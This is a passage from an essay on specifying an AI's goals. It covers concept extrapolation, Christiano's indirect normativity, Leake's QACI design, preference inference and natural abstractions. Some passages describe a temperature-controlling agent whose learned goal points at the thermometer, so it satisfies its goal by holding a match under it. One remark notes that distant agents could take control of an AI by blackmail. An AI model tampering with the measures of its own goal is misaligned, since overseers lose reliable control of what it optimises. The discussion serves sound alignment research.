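The web page *Gliders* describes an eater, a pattern that survives a collision with a glider and destroys the glider. Life Lexicon's *Glider turner* describes collisions that send the glider off on a new path. Life Lexicon's *4g-to-5g reaction* describes a reaction that Dieter Leithner found in 1992, in which four gliders collide and produce five.

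| Collision | Motion rule | Pattern rule |
|---|---|---|
| With an eater | Continues along the old line, over empty cells | Finds no glider |
| With a turner | Continues along the old line, over empty cells | Finds a glider on the new path |
| Four gliders become five | Continues along the old line, whatever is there | Finds five gliders |

Nobody who cared about the glider would choose the motion rule, but the agent can't learn this from its examples. Both rules fit every example, so the odds between them depend only on their lengths. If the motion rule is five bits shorter, the odds are 32 to 1 in its favour, and another million steps without a collision wouldn't change them.

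Watching a collision wouldn't help either, because the agent can compute the whole future of the grid and already knows which cells will be alive. It lacks an example that includes a collision and is labeled with the valued object's location afterwards. The programmers could easily supply that label for the eater. For the four gliders that become five, they would have to decide whether any of the five is the old glider, because nothing in the grid determines the answer.

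Stuart Armstrong calls the task of extending a concept to such cases "concept extrapolation". The AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers examples such as what "mass" should mean after special relativity and whether a new combination of sausage and bread counts as a hot dog. It also discusses whether a concept has only one good extension. The shortest program always provides an extension, but in the glider's case it could easily be the wrong one.

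### Pointing at the record instead of the thing

More examples can even make the result worse, because the locating program can pick out the instrument or person that produced the examples instead of the valued object. For the agent that controls a room's temperature, the examples might be a thermometer's reports of whether the room was warm enough. One program computes the temperature from the physical state of the air, and another reads the thermometer.

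If the thermometer is wrong at random 1% of the time, the program that measures the air doesn't match every example, so its description must include corrections. Measuring surprise as Hutter does, these corrections add about 0.08 bits per example on average, which is 81 bits for 1,000 examples and about 8,100 bits for 100,000. The program that reads the thermometer needs no corrections. Even if that program is a thousand bits longer, its total description is shorter after about 12,400 examples.

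An agent that values this program's output can satisfy its goal by holding a match under the thermometer. De Blanc wanted to define goals in terms of the outside world to prevent this.

The programmers could include cases in which somebody had tampered with the thermometer, and label them correctly. Those examples rule out the thermometer, but not the file in which the programmers typed the labels, which matches every example because it contains the labels themselves. They could also give the program only the state of the world before anyone typed the label, but a program that can run the laws of physics can predict what they will type.

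A program that points at the file won't necessarily be selected, because it has to find the file and decode it. "The average energy of the air in this room" may be so much shorter that a modest number of errors doesn't matter. The intended program has a good chance when the labels are accurate and the object is simple. The risk of selecting the file program instead is greatest for things that are hard to define and that people often judge wrongly, which includes most of what people value.

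### Christiano's reflecting person

Christiano tried to avoid defining valuable things at all, by pointing at a person who could define them. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, took the name from Bostrom, who uses "indirect normativity" for specifying a way of arriving at values instead of listing the values. The design has four steps:

1. Record a large amount of data about one person.
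2. Use the simplest programs that reproduce these data as a mathematical model of the person's brain.
3. Place the model in an imagined environment, with a powerful computer to help it, where it can think about what is good for centuries.
4. Let the AI's utility function U be whatever function the model finally writes down.

Nobody has to carry out steps 2 to 4. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U with the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to compute. The AI would have to act on its best estimate of U, as a mathematician might estimate the number of primes.

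In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) had already pointed out a problem with step 2. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest specification of a person's behaviour will essentially be a description of the universe, and we would have learned nothing about the person alone.

Leuenberger's estimate for a mind-state written out directly suggests this is likely, since a program that computes the universe and reads the recording should be much shorter. The shorter length helps UDASSA, but here it makes the third step fail, because the program prints what the person did in the actual world and has no input for giving the brain a different environment.

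Xu and Kosoy warn that the shortest program might also read its data from a simulation that someone in another universe is running. Other critics worried that the person might become badly confused after centuries alone with a computer. A commenter on *an argument against indirect normativity* didn't think Christiano's approach was on the right track, and warned that distant agents could take control of the AI by blackmail. He added that many other designs have the same weakness.

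Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, his design was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He never presented it as adequate for controlling an AI. People still use it as a standard of comparison. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from Stuart*, a questioner asked how a newer design improved on Christiano's, and liked that Christiano's assumes less about the nature of morality.

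### Locating a block of data

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which she first proposed in 2022, supplies the missing input. The design points at a block of data on a computer, and includes a way to replace that block and see what would have followed. The formal version, published in 2023 by Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, works roughly as follows:

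1. Before anyone launches the AI, a person receives a long and unique block of data q, the "question", and some time later stores an answer.
2. The formula considers all computable universes and searches them for q, and for two large records that help to identify our world.
3. It searches with pairs of programs. The first, f, splits the state of a world into the block and everything else. The second, g, puts a block of the same length back into everything else.
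4. It uses g to replace q with a real request, q′, such as "return a good scoring of actions".
5. It runs the altered world forward, finds the person's answer and reads it as a mathematical formula that gives each possible action of the AI a score.

The AI then looks for an action with a high average score across all the universes and locations the search finds. Pairs of programs get more weight if they are short and fast, and if the altered world shares most of its past with the original.

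The design guards well against programs that output q without locating the real question in the world. The program f can't just contain a copy of q, because it also has to recover every other block that g might put in place of q. It could read some unrelated part of the world and correct the result with a stored string, but if q is random, that string must be as long as q. For a question of 10,000 random bits, all such programs together have a weight of at most about 2^−10,000, while a pair that finds the real question in 500 bits has a weight of 2^−500.

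Data are also easier to define than most valued objects. A member of Leake's research group, commenting on the group's plans in *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, said that making an AI maximise diamonds is harder than aligning it. You would have to define a diamond in a way that still holds under any change of physics. QACI needs only blocks of data that are causally connected to a human being. Its target is a record, so a pointer that picks out a record is not a failure, as it would be if you wanted a warm room.

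The remaining difficulty is finding the right record. An attacker could plant copies of q elsewhere, so the formula selects the matching states closest in time to the point where the search begins. An ordinary copy in a backup file is harder to exclude. If g changes only the backup, the person still reads the old question instead of q′.

Leake and Persson require each answer to carry a signature, a long string derived from the answer and q′ by a procedure that deliberately takes a lot of computation. Someone who never saw q′ couldn't have produced it. But a locating program might compute the signature itself and appear to find an answer that nobody wrote. They hope to find a formal way to rule this out. The formula also rescales the answers found for each location of q so that a hard-to-find answer doesn't count against the location. The rescaling seems to help the backup file too, since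 any stray answers found after changing it would also be scaled up.

An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, was written in the hope that the correct answers would stand out from the garbage its programs were expected to return in the great majority of other worlds. The later version has more safeguards but no proof that the correct answers will stand out. Leake and Persson believed that most of the critical details were in place, though they marked some definitions as tentative, including the one for combining the scores. Leake's index of the research, *the QACI alignment plan*, has a separate heading for the problem of locating the block. Like Christiano's proposal, QACI defines a goal mathematically and depends on an AI that can make good guesses about a quantity it can't compute.

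### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a more direct approach, finding the simplest account of what people want that fits their behaviour, can't work without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, or policy, π = p(R).

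Every reward function fits every policy, since some planner always connects them. Armstrong and Mindermann give three short but useless explanations of any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person wants only to do what π prescribes at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid doing what π prescribes, and always chooses the worst option.

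A program for any of these is only slightly longer than a program for π. No explanation can be much shorter than a program for π, because p and R together generate π. The useless explanations are therefore within c bits of the shortest possible, where c is the small number of bits needed to build one explanation out of another in a reasonable programming language.

The same trick reverses any sensible explanation. Someone who keeps buying chocolate may like it and choose well, or hate it and choose as badly as she can. Changing the sign of both R and p leaves the behaviour the same and adds at most c bits. If c is 10, the true reward function can have at most about 1,000 times the weight of its opposite, and may have less weight than the opposite. More observation can't change the ratio, just as shared experience can't change the odds between identical observers. Armstrong and Mindermann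 already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

Critics have replied that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. A physicist could put the entire history of the universe into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. The comparison holds for prediction, because a physicist predicts from the laws and initial conditions together, so a bad split does no harm. But an AI that serves someone keeps the reward function and discards the planner, so a split that reverses the sign of the reward function would be disastrous.

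The critics have a stronger case against the claim that the true explanation is much longer than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. They argue that a full account of human bias would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, so calling an action a mistake adds information that isn't in the behaviour. The critics answer that human behaviour is very complicated, and that the shortest program for it might work by computing real wants and real biases, in which case the useless explanations would be slightly longer than the true one. This is possible, though nobody can check it, and the reversed explanation would still be within c bits of the true one.

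Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about one another's wants must share assumptions they didn't get from observation, and that an AI needs some of these assumptions too. A few bits can exclude the three useless explanations by name, but others nearly as bad would replace them, much as excluding the thermometer leaves the file of labels.

Christiano's and Leake's designs take the AI's goal from what a person would write in answer to a new question, q′, so they don't have to separate the person's wants from their mistakes. The answer will then include those mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently when the same questions come in a different order, so the AI's goal could depend on how q′ is worded.

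## Whether cheaply located structures are natural abstractions

A program that matches every example can still pick out the wrong thing, such as a thermometer's reading instead of the air temperature. This would happen less often if the world were already divided into the objects people have in mind, so that a person and an AI would both arrive at them. Wentworth (2021) proposed in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* that the world is largely divided this way.

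The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that, for most systems, all the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself, and that these summaries are the objects and categories of ordinary thought. It also claims that many kinds of learner, human or artificial, will arrive at roughly the same summaries. For example, a mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. The position of each hair has no effect that the mouse could predict, so any sensible model of the chase leaves the hairs out.

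Neither claim is about program length. The shortest locating program finds whatever takes the fewest bits to specify, whether or not anyone would have a concept for it.

### Two conditions for a natural latent

A latent is a variable that someone adds to a model to explain observations, such as the unknown bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural for the parts X₁ to Xₙ of a system if it meets two conditions:

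1. Mediation: once you know Λ, the parts tell you nothing more about one another.
2. Redundancy: you can work out Λ from any one part alone.

In symbols,

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_i) = 0 \text{ for every } i$$

where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the average number of bits it takes to specify Λ to someone who already knows Xᵢ.

The temperature of a gas in a closed box nearly satisfies both mediation and redundancy. You can estimate it very precisely from any small chunk of the gas, and once you know the temperature, the details of two well-separated chunks are unrelated because the atoms move chaotically. You can also tell from any chunk whether the gas is above 20 degrees, but this variable fails mediation because two chunks would still share their exact temperature. A list of every atom's velocity satisfies mediation but fails redundancy.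 A natural latent contains the least information that satisfies mediation and the most that satisfies redundancy.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell allow errors, measured in bits:

$$D_{KL}\Big(P(X,\Lambda)\,\Big\|\,P(\Lambda)\prod_i P(X_i\mid\Lambda)\Big) \le \epsilon_{med} \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_i) \le \epsilon_{red}$$

The left-hand quantity is the divergence de Blanc used to compare two models. Here it measures the expected extra description length from treating the parts as independent given Λ when they are not quite independent.

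### Translating between two models

Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the same world. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models give the same probabilities to observations of two parts, X₁ and X₂, and that Alice and Bob agree on the boundary between them. They also assume that each model has a latent that satisfies mediation for these parts, though the two latents may otherwise be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

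Bob's latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common. If Alice's latent is recoverable from either part alone, it belongs to what they have in common, so Bob's latent determines it. For the converse, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each accounts for everything it has in common with the other. Alice's guarantee has to hold in both cases, so her latent must be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

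When the conditions hold only approximately, Bob's latent determines Alice's to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this bound with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median result of each. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so ε_med is zero. The two medians almost always agree unless the coin is nearly fair, and someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, which is ε_red. The bias therefore determines the first median to within about 0.12 bits.

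If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept under different names. An agent whose goal is stated in terms of a natural latent could therefore keep that goal after adopting a new physical model, if the new model made the same predictions about the two parts and explained their connection. De Blanc's search for a good map could not guarantee this. But the theorem proves only that a translation exists, and the agent still has to find it.

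A natural latent may also not exist. An exact one requires a quantity that each part determines and that, once known, leaves the parts independent. Wentworth and Lorell earlier worked with a looser, stochastic kind of latent, which gave weaker guarantees. According to the post introducing *Natural Latents*, they later proved that a deterministic natural latent exists wherever a stochastic one does.

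### The kind and the individual

To locate one tree, a program needs a test for trees and an index number. If the test takes t bits and there are N trees, the total is about t + log₂ N bits. With a trillion trees, the index takes 40 bits.

Only the test is relevant to whether "tree" is a natural concept. A blog post also called *Natural Latents* makes the distinction for dogs. Someone who thinks of dogs as a kind of thing wants to separate what is true of dogs in general from the details of any one dog, and the general part is a natural latent across individual dogs.

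As the number of similar trees grows, picking out one of them takes a longer index, but the concept of a tree becomes more natural. In the discussion of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth imagines that the Earth has been destroyed and one tree remains. Much of the tree's genetic sequence would no longer predict anything far away, so the sequence would not be a natural abstraction, though it could be one if there were many similar trees. Yet the last tree is the easiest to index, because "the tree" is enough to identify it.

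Every cell of that last tree would still contain the sequence, so the sequence would remain redundant across the tree's parts. Whether the sequence counts as natural depends on which parts you compare.

An individual can also be a natural unit across time. Wentworth and Lorell consider a process in which some features persist and the rest are randomly scrambled. The persistent features are a natural latent between the earlier and later states. A friend fits this fairly well. Someone who spends an hour with her in March and another in June finds the same face, voice and memories, and given those, the other details of the two hours are nearly unrelated. But Hutter's address for one person takes 111 bits, not counting the bits needed to define a person.

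| Structure | Bits to locate | Natural latent? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of a gas | Few | Yes, across chunks of the gas |
| First atom on a program's list | Few | No, its velocity reveals almost nothing about the rest |
| Number of objects on a floor, if it is three | Few | No, none of the objects reveals it |
| A particular friend | Many | Yes, across the hours of her life |
| A typical atom in a gas | Many | No |

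### Redundancy as a discount on the address

Structures that take few bits to locate overlap with natural abstractions, because a variable recorded in many parts of the world can be read in many places. Suppose a box of gas has 2^20 chunks with 2^30 atoms in each. A program that reads a chunk's temperature to the nearest degree might need 40 bits to define temperature and 20 to choose the chunk, or 60 in all. A program that reads one atom's velocity might need 10 bits to define velocity and 50 to choose the atom, which is also 60.

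Each program has a weight of 2^−60. But any of the 2^20 chunks gives the same temperature, so the programs that print it have a combined weight of

$$2^{20} \times 2^{-60} = 2^{-40}$$

The bits that choose a chunk have cancelled out. The atom's velocity has no other record in the box, so its weight stays at 2^−60, a million times less.

The discount works as it does for copies of a person, and it can't exceed the length of the address. Even with the discount, the temperature can take more bits to locate than other things in the box. If the program numbers chunks and atoms with a code in which low numbers are short, the first atom in the first chunk might have an address of two bits. Its velocity would then take 12 bits to locate, far fewer than the temperature.

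Renumbering the chunks gives a different atom the short description, but the temperature keeps the same total weight because it can be read wherever the numbering starts. Redundancy therefore removes some of the dependence on the reference machine, though the 40 bits that define temperature still depend on it.

This suggests a safeguard for an agent that values warmth. Its designers could require a locating program to give the same answer when it uses records from many separate places. A match held under the thermometer changes one record but barely changes those in the air. The designers would have to impose this requirement because the shortest program that fits the examples won't meet it by default.

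A redundant variable can have a short locating program even when the variable itself is very long. Wentworth points out that people can talk about the genetic sequence that trees share, and work out how to estimate it, without knowing what it is. A locating program takes the world as input, so it needs only an instruction to read what the cells have in common and doesn't have to contain the sequence.

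### Condensation

The total length of a description doesn't determine which concepts it uses. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, adds a requirement that sometimes determines them. Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. A clerk has a library of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk then fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk fetches, regardless of how much the library stores or how much the clerk has to think.

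Demski's example is a library that covers fluid mechanics and population dynamics, which both use differential equations. Suppose a full answer on either subject takes 100 bits, and 60 of those bits are the shared mathematics.

| Library | Fluids | Populations | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One compressed notebook | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| A separate notebook for each subject | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| A shared notebook on equations and two short ones | 100 | 100 | 140 |

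The first and third libraries both store 140 bits, so description length doesn't distinguish them. Only the third needs the minimum for every combination of questions. Eisenstat calls such an arrangement a perfect condensation and proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same material must approximately correspond. *Elementary condensation* (2026) says roughly that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are, and that any two agents who divide the data well enough will agree on it.

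A world program with a locating program for each observer resembles a library with one notebook used for every question and a private notebook for each question. Condensation, Eisenstat's theory, adds notebooks shared by some of the questions. The test for whether something is a tree goes into a notebook used for every question about a tree, and each tree's index goes into its own notebook. Natural latents, as Demski understands them, leave out notebooks tagged for only one question. Condensation records the kind and the individual separately, while the length of a locating program combines them into one number.

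Some material has no perfect condensation. For example, after tossing two fair coins, we can ask how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Each answer takes one bit and any two take two bits, but all three also take only two, because any two answers determine the third. No library of notebooks achieves all these lengths at once. If each question has its own one-bit notebook, answering all three requires reading three bits. If we instead work out the match from the other two notebooks, answering that question alone requires reading two bits. Demski traces failures of this kind to interaction information, a measure of what three or more variables share, which can be negative.

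Demski also finds the rules of the desk artificial. If visitors asked only one question at a time, the clerk could compress each answer separately and would not need a notebook on differential equations. The second library in the table would then do as well as the third. Counting storage as well as retrieval might make the shared notebook useful again, but nobody has worked out that theory. In a later post, *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski calls the sorted library's advantage "local relevance", meaning that you can answer a typical question from a small part of the library.

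*Research directions in condensation* (2026) lists further problems. It defines a condition called almost perfect condensation, under which two libraries should correspond notebook by notebook if their concepts are far enough apart. A picture of a tree may not qualify, because one concept gives the tree's rough shape and another the shape of a branch, and the condition cannot cleanly separate them when the branch is nearly as large as the tree. It is also not yet clear how almost perfect condensation relates to compression, so the connection between short descriptions and shared concepts is still incomplete.

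### What the critics found missing

In 2023, critics listed several gaps in Wentworth's earlier proofs, and he agreed with many of them. One was that the results concerned infinite distances. His telephone theorem describes a chain of parts in which each part affects only the next. Far enough along the chain, each part passes on almost perfectly whatever information about the first part has survived. But the speed of a turning gear matters to someone a few feet away, while noise has wiped out any information about it in another galaxy, so in the limit the gear's speed would not be an abstraction. The 2025 theorem answers this objection because it applies to two parts at any distance and gives the error in bits.

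The critics also pointed out that the definitions depend on how you divide the world. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But if you describe the same pair by its centre of mass and the distance and direction from one particle to the other, the separation doesn't reveal the side, so nothing is redundant. Wentworth replied that physical effects are local, which strongly favours dividing the world into patches of space. One critic was doubtful because physicists use the centre of mass all the time.

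Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes an agreed division instead of deriving one, so this objection stands. Even the way observations are grouped matters. One roll of a die reveals little about its bias, but if you divide 1,000 rolls into two halves, either half reveals it well. The choice of division is like the choice of reference machine in locating cost, but it leaves less room for arbitrary results, because relabelling the states within each part never changes which latents are natural, while it can change the length of any program.

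A third gap is that the theorem ignores the difficulty of computation. Suppose every patch of a world contains a scrambled copy of some number, and the scrambling is easy to do but practically impossible to undo. Each patch then determines the original number, so the number can be a natural latent. The scrambled version is an equally good one. By the theorem's standard, a mind that thinks in scrambled numbers has the same concept as a mind that thinks in the originals, even though in practice it could never work out what the other meant. Description length also ignores this difficulty, as the case of the encrypted mind showed, and so does condensation, which does not count the clerk's computation.

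These theorems also don't show that real learners find natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited capacity would tend to find them, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that connects the parts. That is plausible, but proving it would require a theory of what learners can learn from limited data and computation.

### Whether different minds share concepts

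Wentworth and Lorell regard convergence as an observed fact. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it. If a child had 32,768 concepts ready, picking one out would take 15 bits. Picking out an arbitrary set of atomic arrangements would take astronomically more. People who share a concept can therefore specify it to each other in few bits, however long its definition would be in the language of physics.

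Brain scans give some support. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post describes an experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues (2011), who showed people the names of tools and dwellings and, separately, drawings of them. They trained a classifier on all but one participant's brain responses to the words, then tested whether it could tell tools from dwellings using the remaining participant's responses to the drawings. It did so reliably for 8 of the 12 participants. This is good evidence of shared concepts among people of similar background, though the categories were few and very different.

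The same commenter gives a case where two groups did not share an abstraction. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, which made little sense because it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators had just as much trouble understanding the anthropologists' maps.

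For AI systems, Wentworth and Lorell cite work by Huh and colleagues (2024) suggesting that different neural networks largely converge on common internal representations. They also cite engineers' success in merging separately trained networks. But a 2019 study of the language model BERT found that different training runs generalised differently to new tasks. A 2023 study found that several networks trained on a group theory problem learned different representations, even with the same architecture and the same data in the same order. Both studies used models far smaller than those of 2026.

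Large models may also converge because most of them learn from photographs, text and code that people made, and so absorb human concepts from the data. A model trained to predict English captions for pictures would need English categories whether or not those categories were natural. A stronger test would compare learners that have different senses and use no human-made data. Agreement between them would still be evidence only about kinds such as "tree", not about how many bits it takes to locate a particular tree.

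### Whether cheapness is a reason to value something

Wentworth thinks that human values are expressed in terms of natural abstractions. Information that is relevant to many things in many places is likely to be relevant to whatever an agent cares about, so natural abstractions should also be the inputs to its values. Dai's view that values can be arbitrary counts against this.

The two views are compatible as long as Wentworth's claim covers only the inputs to preferences. Temperature is a natural variable, but nothing about it makes 20 degrees better than 5. Someone who loves chocolate and someone who hates it have the same concept of chocolate. Natural abstractions might therefore help an AI understand what a person's preferences are about, but the AI can't use them to tell a reward function from its opposite.

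Even some of the inputs may not be natural abstractions. A commenter on Wentworth's post found the hypothesis more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", which probably depends on human social instincts. Those instincts evolved through a long and partly accidental history, so they could take many bits to describe. The commenter added that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it. If enough courts act on a peculiar idea of justice, anyone who wants to predict their rulings has to learn it.

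People also redraw their concepts to suit what they want. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, that rule would have let any owner forbid flights overhead. The law changed because the old definition would have obstructed people who wanted to travel, even though the air itself was the same as before.

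A short description of a kind is useful because it makes the kind easier to point to and perhaps easier for others to learn, but a short index has no similar benefit. Garrabrant cares more about life that arises from simple laws, but that is a preference about the world program, not a reason to prefer the person at number 1 on a list to the person at number 1,000,000. Most people would give up the first atom on any list to save a friend, even though the friend's address is far longer.

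Naturalness also doesn't determine what to value. When only one tree is left, its genetic sequence no longer predicts anything far away, so by Wentworth's account it is no longer a natural abstraction. Yet many people would try harder to save that tree than any of the trillion before it.
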